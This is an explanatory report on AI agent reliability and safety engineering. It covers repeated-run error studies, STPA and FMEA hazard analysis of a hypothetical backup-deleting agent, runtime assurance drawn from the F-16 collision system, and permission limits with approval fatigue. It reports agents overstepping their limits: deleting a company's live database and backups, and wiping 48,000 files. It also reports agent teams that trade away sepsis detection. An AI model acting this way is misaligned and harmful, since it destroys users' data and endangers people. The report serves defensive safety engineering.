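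Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed in only some runs. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. That measure is too generous because it counts a family as solved if any one of 16 tries is right, even if the model always fails one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Those 15 models didn't fail through bad luck, and a vote among them would have returned the wrong answer.

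Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning before answering helped a lot with text tasks but little with visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how these models do on everyday requests. The researchers work for Google and used a Gemini model as the grader, though OpenAI's models took the top two places.

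Nobody measured how consistent people are. Four people answered the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If people did equally well on the variants and their errors were independent, a person would get all four questions right in about 68% of families on a single attempt at each. The test shows that these models are less dependable than their best scores suggest, but not whether they are less dependable than people.

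### Repeatable errors and varying errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the distinction between Agent A and Agent B a mathematical form. They split a model's error into a repeatable part, called bias, and a part that varies from run to run, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug ten times, scoring 1 if its code passes a test and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance of its scores from the target, 1. The bias is the distance of its average score from the target, and the variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their average. If the agent succeeds six times, its average score is 0.6, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to an error of 0.40.

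| Successes in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Varying share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025, on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

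The varying share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting the researchers tried. Models reason longer about harder questions, which could explain the pattern, so they divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly larger varying share but about the same accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because a confused model may both reason for longer and answer unpredictably. In fact, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the varying share tended to fall slightly.

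The results for larger models were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more repeatable. On the hardest questions, the share of error that varied between runs stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

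Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. Averaging is possible for exam answers, but not for an irreversible action such as wiping a disk.

This distinction helps engineers choose a fix. If they repeated the PocketOS task 100 times and the agent deleted the volume in 95 runs, the error would be repeatable, and a clearer label or instruction might fix it. If the agent deleted the volume in only two runs, a few successful trials would be almost no evidence that a fix worked, and the company would do better to make the deletion reversible.

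### The case against "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues take their measurements as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which criticises research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, argues that the measure can't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be about 99.9% "incoherent", yet it would almost never make a mistake and could still pursue a harmful goal very competently. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. The table above illustrates the problem. On a single pass/fail test, the varying share always equals the success rate, so an agent that improves from six successes in ten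 to nine becomes more "incoherent".

The post also criticizes the paper for selective emphasis, since larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so in most of the experiments. It argues that the small models in the artificial task failed because they lacked ability, so their failures are not evidence about models that have the ability but the wrong aim. It also rejects the theoretical argument that systems which steadily pursue one objective are vanishingly rare among all possible systems, because systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare and developers build them on purpose.

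A reply from the paper's side accepted some of these points, agreeing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The later version of the paper replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in most places. In the accompanying summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding, which the critical post did not dispute.

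The critics are right about the larger conclusion. How much a model's answers vary on an exam is weak evidence of whether a future system would steadily pursue a bad goal, especially because the method needs a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues concede that an error in the training objective would count as bias and could dominate as models improve. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had an error of this kind.

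The objection doesn't undermine the finding about long tasks, and the definition may even support it. Accuracy is lower on questions that take longer, and on pass/fail tests lower accuracy would tend to reduce the varying share, but the share rose.

### Whether capability will bring reliability

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models will become reliable without separate effort. Those who think they will can point out that an agent that never fails is consistent, so enough accuracy must eventually bring consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* offers some support. Ranking its 18 models by single-try accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by success on all 16 tries, with only two neighbouring pairs changing places. New versions also improved quickly, with Claude Fable 5.1 getting all 16 right in 49.7% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 in 73.7%.

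Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft of their study. They accept that perfect accuracy would settle the matter but think agents are far from it. For unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, they think accuracy must reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one.

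They also admit that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. The choice of curve can change the forecast by many years. In an invented example, an agent's success rate rises from 70% to 80% in two years. On a straight line, it reaches 100% in four more years. If the failure rate instead keeps falling by a third every two years, as it did from 30% to 20%, it takes about 26 more years to reach 0.1%. Two years of data can't show which curve is right, and both forecasts depend on the pace of AI research staying the same.

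The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. Kelly and colleagues gave their models single questions with no tools, while the Princeton agents had to browse, call tools and deal with customers over many steps. In tasks that long, one different choice early on can change everything that follows. The Princeton study also covers models only up to mid-2026. Nobody has yet published the same repeated tests of the newest models on long agent tasks, and those would be the most useful addition to this debate.

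Even such tests wouldn't show why a model had improved. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models for better calibration and fewer violations, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their methods private. If they are right, some of the progress that seems to have resulted from greater capability came from separate work. A developer could test this by training two copies of the same model, adding a reward for getting the same task right every time to only one of them, and comparing the two at equal accuracy.

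Current evidence suggests that greater capability makes failures rarer, and on short questions it has done so quickly. It has done less to help agents recognise which tasks they are about to fail, so that problem seems most in need of separate work.

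## Finding hazards before release: a worked analysis of an agent that deletes files

Repeated tests measure how often an agent fails at a chosen set of tasks. Hazard analysis is a way to find dangerous situations on paper before a system runs, including ones that nobody has thought to test. Two of the best-known methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In FMEA, the analyst lists a system's parts, asks how each could fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. In STPA, a newer method by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, the analyst starts from the harm to avoid and asks how control of the whole system could become unsafe, even if no part fails.

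The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them as designed, and the cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who asked only how the device could break would not have predicted this.

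### An agent that clears out old backups

A hypothetical company keeps its customer database in the cloud. A backup program runs at 2 a.m. every night. On the first of each month it writes a full copy of the database, and on the remaining nights it writes a smaller file with everything that has changed since that full copy. To restore the database as it stood on a later day in the month, the company needs both that day's change file and that month's full copy.

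Each night at 1 a.m., an AI agent deletes backups more than 30 days old. It must spare files under a legal hold (an order to keep records for a court case) and make room if storage runs short. A short script could apply the age limit, but the legal holds arrive as emails and the file names are messy, so the company uses an agent. The danger is real, since PocketOS lost its live database and the attached backups when an agent deleted them.

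STPA begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable:

- L-1: The company permanently loses customers' data.
- L-2: The company breaks a legal duty to keep or erase records.

The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

- H-1: The company cannot restore its database as it stood on each of the last 30 days (leads to L-1).
- H-2: A record that the company must keep is missing (L-2).
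- H-3: A record that the company must erase is still in storage (L-2).

The list omits "the agent deletes the wrong file" because Leveson and Thomas would class it as a cause. They warn that analysts who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

The next step is a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In words, it looks like this:

| Controller and what it controls | Commands | Feedback |
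|---|---|---|
| Operations manager, over the agent | Age limit, legal holds, "stop" | A report every Monday on what the agent deleted |
| Agent, over the storage | List files, delete a file | File names, dates and sizes; "deleted" |
| Backup program, over the storage | Write a file | "Upload complete" |

The diagram already shows some weaknesses. The agent and the backup program change the same storage, but neither gets information from the other. The manager may learn of a bad deletion six days late. Nobody receives evidence that a backup can be restored.

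### Four ways a deletion can be unsafe

The analyst next asks when each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. Each entry must state the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because a command that was always unsafe should not be in the design.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent deletes nothing when storage is nearly full, so the night's backup doesn't fit | H-1 |
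| Not given | The agent leaves a file in place after the legal deadline for erasing it | H-3 |
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes a full copy that recent change files still need | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes a file under a legal hold | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the old full copy before a usable new one exists | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | The agent ends a clear-out while storage is still nearly full | H-1 |
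| Continued too long | The agent keeps deleting after the manager says "stop" | H-1, H-2 |

A single deletion is over in an instant, so the last two rows apply to the clear-out as a whole.

The row about order describes a fault that is already in the schedule. At 1 a.m. on 1 September, the full copy from 1 August is 30 days and 23 hours old, so the agent deletes it. The backup program doesn't start the next full copy until 2 a.m. The company therefore has no backup it can restore for at least an hour, and if the upload fails that night, it has none until somebody notices. This happens seven times a year, after each 31-day month. A tester who tried the system at the end of April would miss the fault, because after a 30-day month the old copy is still an hour short of the limit on the first and the agent deletes it a day later, leaving no gap.

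The problem in the row about change files would happen more often. When the agent deletes April's full copy on 2 May, April's change files become useless. The company can then restore its data only as it was on 1 May, although the age limit was supposed to give it 30 days to choose from. It would discover this when a bug had been corrupting records for a week and it wanted an earlier copy.

In both cases, the agent, the backup program and the storage all do what their instructions require.

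### Causes and written constraints

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. For the deletion of the only usable full copy, the causes include:

- A flawed rule. The age limit counts days, not usable copies.
- A wrong picture of the storage. The agent treats any recent file of normal size as a good backup. If an engineer changed the encryption key in June and then lost it, every later backup would look normal and be unreadable.
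- An unsafe instruction from above. The manager cuts the limit to 14 days to save money, without knowing that full copies are monthly.
- Faulty execution. The agent asks the storage service to delete a file called "full-latest", and the service puts the request in a queue. At 2 a.m. the backup program writes the new copy under the same name, and the service then deletes that one.

The analyst turns each unsafe action into its opposite to get a safety constraint:

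- C-1: The agent must not delete a full copy until the company has verified a newer one, stored separately.
- C-2: The agent must keep a full copy for as long as any change file from the last 30 days depends on it.
- C-3: The agent must not delete a file under a legal hold, and must keep any file whose status is unclear.
- C-4: If storage is nearly full and these limits leave nothing to delete, the agent must alert the manager before the next backup is due.
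- C-5: The agent must delete nothing more once the manager says "stop".
- C-6: If the company loses the ability to restore any of the last 30 days, the system must detect this within 24 hours and suspend all deletions.

"Verified" in C-1 has to mean that a person or program restored the copy on a spare machine and found the customer records there. A check that the stored file matches the uploaded one would pass even if nobody could decrypt the file. C-2 keeps each full copy for about 60 days, so the company pays to store two at a time. Constraints can also conflict, for example when the only verified copy contains a record that the company must erase this week. The company then has to make and verify a new copy without that record before it deletes the old one.

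C-6 applies when prevention has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) pairs constraints in the same way for advanced AI models. Safeguards must at least match the deployed model's abilities, and if they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

None of these sentences prevents a deletion until a mechanism outside the agent enforces it, but they specify what that mechanism has to check.

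### The same agent, part by part

An FMEA of the backup agent starts with a list of its parts. For each way a part could fail, the analyst scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes this procedure, but its detection scale seems reversed. It gives a 5 to the causes that existing checks are most likely to catch, which would rank well-guarded faults higher. In this report's table, 5 means hardest to catch.

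| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model misreads a date | Agent deletes one recent file | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Monday report doesn't arrive | Manager can't see what the agent deleted | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Server clock jumps a year ahead | Every backup looks old, and the agent deletes them all | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Upload breaks off | One night's backup is missing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
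| Agent's access token expires | No deletions, and storage slowly fills | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The clock is a useful find that the STPA analysis missed because its diagram doesn't include one. A thorough STPA analyst could have found it by asking how the agent's information might be wrong, but listing the parts is more direct. C-1 would still have saved the newest verified full copy, because the constraint applies whatever the reason for the deletion.

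FMEA misses the gap at the end of a 31-day month because nothing fails. It also underrates the broken upload. The severity of 2 is right only if the company can fall back on earlier backups, which it can on most nights but not on 1 September. Sulaman and colleagues describe this as a general limit of FMEA, which considers one cause of an effect at a time. The priority numbers also wrongly rank a missing report above the loss of every backup.

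### Comparisons in conventional systems

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, using far fewer resources. They are promoting their own method, and independent evidence is more mixed.

Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The paper's diagram shows 13 in common, 8 found only by FMEA and 9 found only by STPA. But its matching table lists 11 found only by STPA, because two of STPA's hazards each correspond to two of FMEA's. On either count, STPA missed 8 hazards, which contradicts the claim that it finds every hazard. STPA explained causes better, especially delayed or corrupted messages between components. Of the hazards that only one method found, those caused by interactions between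 components all came from STPA.

One researcher did the STPA and another did the FMEA, so the differences may partly reflect who did each analysis. The researchers conclude that the methods complemented each other.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in three groups analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method for each system. The third method was fault tree analysis, in which the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

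| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

The shares add up to 100% because they compare each method's output with the combined output of all three. They therefore show which method produced the longest list, not how much of the real danger each one identified. STPA also took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost, though the students were beginners. It produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

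In a 2014 review of the methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari described practical experience with STPA as very positive and noted that it had found faults in some systems that older methods overlooked. The comparisons support using STPA alongside FMEA for software that interacts with people and other software. For the backup agent, a second analysis would take perhaps a day's work, which is worthwhile if it finds the problem with the clock.

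### STPA applied to AI

Most applications of STPA to AI are recent. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies it to three systems, built on linear regression, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and image generation, and identifies possible sources of harm in both development and operation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adapts the method to products that contain machine learning. In one of its examples, an output check intended as a safeguard suppresses correct answers.

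*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the backup example. Its agent resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, disclosing the reason. The calendar and the email service both work, so an FMEA of the tools would show no fault.

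The researchers asked what everyone affected, including the colleagues, valued, and turned each value into a possible loss. Privacy became "private information leaks", and timely communication became "attendees learn of changes late". From these losses they wrote two requirements: notifications must leave out private details unless the user authorises sharing them, and the agent must promptly notify everyone else of every change. They then translated the requirements into exact rules about which data each tool may receive and the order in which the agent must use its tools.

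A program tested the rules by searching a formal model of the agent for leaks, trying every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants. This is a stronger guarantee than a run of successful tests, but it covers only the model, not a working product. It also depends on correct labels, because a rule against emailing private data won't protect a private appointment that is marked public in the calendar.

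These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems and get sensible constraints from it. A trial comparing the number of incidents between teams that used STPA on their agents and teams that didn't would be better evidence that it prevents harm.

### When several agents share control

Suppose the company splits the backup work among three agents, one that makes copies, one that tests them and one that deletes. Each might rely on the others to make sure the company can restore its data. Leveson and Thomas warn of this "diffusion of responsibility" wherever several controllers act on the same process, and experiments have measured it in teams of AI agents.

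*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why. In its main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

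Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to put first. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To reach 95%, a program had to treat at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

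Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not consistently have wider gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

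The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after allowing for each behaviour.

| Behaviours allowed for | Single agent's advantage in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
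| Testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovery and attempted fixes | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The largest drop is in attempted fixes, which suggests that agents in teams often detected a problem but didn't try to fix it because it lay outside their assigned part. This restraint is partly good, since users want agents to stay within their tasks, but if every agent does so, none of them handles problems that belong to the whole system.

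Many obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document did not make agents test or discover more, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their individual decisions more cautious.

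The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the testing and fixing, so something else could have influenced both those behaviours and the results. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's. A higher safety score also doesn't always mean a better decision, because a program that treated every patient would score perfectly. The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable, but other standards are possible.

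The results suggest another constraint for the three backup agents. Before each clear-out, one named agent or person must confirm that the company can restore its data, and must have the authority to stop the other agents.

### Objections to STPA

Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably get different results. The handbook describes the four kinds of unsafe action as "provably complete", but that completeness covers only the ways a command can be wrong. An analyst still has to think of the circumstances, and nothing in the method prompts anyone to consider months with 31 days. The written trail partly remedies this, because every constraint can be traced back to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, so a second analyst can look for gaps without starting again.

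Language models can help draft the lists, but a tool that uses them has hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built around a language model. The hazards it found included unlogged model calls, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis.

STPA also gives no probabilities, so an analyst who finds 50 unsafe actions can use it to rank them only by how serious the resulting losses would be. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random, so a calculated probability can give false comfort. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected one cell to vent in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

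Their argument is weaker for language models than for ordinary software, because engineers can measure a model's failure rate by repeating a task. That rate may not hold if the wording or surroundings change, but it could still help a company decide which constraint to build first. Engineers can use STPA to find situations to test, then run the task repeatedly in each one to estimate how often the model fails.

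The size of the analysis is a harder problem. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. A general-purpose agent that can type any command into a computer has no fixed list of commands, and nobody can list all its uses. Doshi and colleagues accept this limit and confine their approach to agents with one narrow task.

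Companies will use general-purpose agents anyway, so a compromise is to analyse an agent's most damaging actions instead of its uses. However many jobs an agent has, it can do serious harm through a fairly short list of actions, such as deleting data, spending money, publishing information and granting access. This analysis would miss harm from misleading advice, which involves no dangerous command.

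The last objection is that STPA needs an account of why a controller acts, and nobody can diagram a language model's reasons. *RL-STPA* (2026) acknowledges that the steps need reinterpreting when the controller's rules come from training rather than from an engineer. But STPA has always had this difficulty with people. Analysts can't inspect a pilot's beliefs, so they consider what the pilot might wrongly believe and design the aircraft to limit the damage. C-1 likewise protects the last good backup whether the agent misread a date, misunderstood an email or acted for no reason anyone can find.

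The company should require that a verified copy always exists, and apply that constraint to every command that could remove one. Limiting only "delete a file", which the diagram lists as the agent's dangerous command, would not be enough. An agent that needs space might instead overwrite a backup with an empty file, or change a setting so that the storage service erases the backup the next day.

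## Limiting what a system can do: from fighter jets to software agents

Engineers can enforce a safety limit through runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately checked mechanism blocks or overrides a complex system that is about to cross the limit. One of the best-documented examples is in the F-16 fighter jet, where the mechanism can override the human pilot.

On 5 May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet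 above the ground. The system had already taken over by the time the pilot came round and started to pull up himself, according to *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit).

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and motion and a digital map of the terrain, and needs no extra sensors. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* describes how it works. The software scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance to form a single outline of the ground. It then predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb.

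The software repeats this prediction continuously and does nothing as long as the predicted path clears the ground by a safety margin. When the path touches the outline, the autopilot takes control, flies the recovery, and hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

The system therefore acts at the last chance to escape, whatever the altitude. A pilot can fly level just above a plain without setting it off, but in a steep dive it may act thousands of feet up. For the same reason, the engineers measured the margin in seconds. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft descending at 600 feet a second loses 900 feet in that time, and one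 descending at 100 feet a second loses 150.

### Why preventing crashes came third

Although the system's only purpose is to prevent collisions, its designers ranked that requirement third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

"Do no harm" comes first because an autopilot with this much authority can cause a crash. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and stays off if a part it depends on has failed. It also stays off during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly to recover safely.

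"Do not interfere" comes second because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues recount that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. For example, a design that would prevent 98% of crashes if left on would prevent only 49% if it annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for half their flights. A design that acted later and prevented 90% of crashes would save far more people if pilots left it on. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose a smaller margin for low flying.

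Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Her team concluded that a new system had to produce no nuisance alarms and act by itself.

Because of this ranking, the system does nothing if the navigation unit fails during a real dive, and a disoriented pilot can cancel a correct recovery.

### The record so far

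The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

The count of saves comes from a developer, and counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened. In the 2016 case, the instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had recovered the jet. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that they worked it out from the cockpit recording, and that the student had less than four seconds to live. Recordings like this make the count fairly credible, even if one or two of the pilots might have woken in time.

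Shapiro also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is very probably below about one in 560. The tests provide little evidence about dangers that Auto GCAS was not designed to prevent, such as mid-air collisions, which account for roughly 24% of F-16 losses according to AFRL. Engineers have flight-tested a version that does prevent these collisions, but it lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

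### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of a general design called the Simplex architecture. A primary controller does the job well but is too complex for anyone to verify fully. A simple backup controller does something safe. A monitor detects danger, and a switch passes control between the two controllers.

The monitor has to act before the danger arrives. Take a car heading for a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a. It can stop only if its distance from the wall is at least

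v² / (2a).

A car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 24 metres from an obstacle when it starts braking, a crash is already unavoidable. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the monitor must step in at least 35 metres before the obstacle.

In one common version, the monitor predicts the result of each command before passing it on. If the backup could still bring the system to safety from the resulting state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The system therefore only enters states from which the backup can recover, so it stays safe however badly the primary controller performs.

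This is attractive for AI, because engineers can check the monitor and the backup without understanding the neural network they protect against. They also don't have to repeat the whole check whenever a developer updates the network. But the guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The monitor can measure the danger. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, whereas the Cruise robotaxi had no reliable position for the person beneath it.
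- A safe alternative exists. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft can climb or circle.
- There is time to reach it. A perfect monitor that reacts at 24 metres still lets the car hit the wall.

The prediction must also be accurate enough, since a guarantee about a model of the car is of little use if the real road is icy. Hobbs and colleagues also note that the design adds cost, complexity and more parts that can fail. They advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job.

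### Six limits for a software agent

For a coding agent, the language model is the primary controller, and the simplest backup is to block a command and leave everything as it is. Companies can use several kinds of limits that catch different errors.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Any action outside the permission | A wrong use of a permitted action |
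| Separate test and live systems | Damage to the live system during testing | A fault that testing doesn't reveal |
| Delayed deletion | A loss that someone notices in time | A loss nobody notices, or an overwritten file |
| Independent backups | Permanent loss of older data | Downtime, lost recent changes, emails already sent |
| Spending and rate limits | A mistake repeated many times | One large mistake |
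| Confirmation | A mistake the person recognises | A mistake the person approves |

**Permissions.** Ji and colleagues borrow three elements from an American standard for access control: the action, the object and the environment. The hypothetical backup agent might have permission to delete (action) files more than 30 days old (object) in the backup store (environment). It then cannot access the live database, even if it misunderstands its task, but it can still delete an old file that a court has ordered the company to keep.

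Permissions can be broader than they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without asking the user first. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost everything. Narrow permissions also take work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

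A test system is separate only if its passwords and tokens fail on the live one. At PocketOS, one token worked on both. A company can check the separation by trying to make a harmless change to the live system with every credential the agent could find. Even if the systems are separate, a test copy with 100 invented customers may not reveal a fault that appears with 100,000 real ones.

**Delayed deletion.** An aircraft approaches the ground over several seconds, which leaves time for a safe recovery, but a deletion command can destroy data at once. Delaying the deletion creates that time. The length of the delay should depend on how long a loss could go unnoticed. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, so a 48-hour delay is too short. Four days would also cover a long weekend. The company has to pay for the extra storage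 and make an exception for data it must erase immediately.

**Independent backups.** A backup is independent if the agent has no credential that can change it. Such a backup protects against deletions that nobody foresaw, including ones that bypass the delay. It protects less well against slow corruption, because a nightly backup copies the damaged records too. If the company keeps copies for 30 days and discovers the damage after 40, every copy it still has contains the damage.

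**Spending and rate limits.** In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A limit of 20 deletions a minute would have kept the loss below 40 files. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent did its damage with one command. Limiting the amount of data an agent can delete would cover both cases. Similarly, a spending limit of $500 a day would stop an agent that keeps renting servers by mistake, but would not prevent one mistaken $400 purchase. Someone has to raise these limits for legitimate bulk jobs, and may then forget to lower them.

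### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to confirm is the most flexible limit, because a person can recognise a mistake that no rule describes, but it works only if they read the request. According to Anthropic's first post, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they approved 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

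A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests carefully. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work for Anthropic and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may refuse more often in their own work. But low stakes don't readily explain why the testers became less careful after more prompts.

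A quarter of interactive sessions with coding agents start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The F-16's designers feared that people would switch off a safety system, and users of coding agents already do this often.

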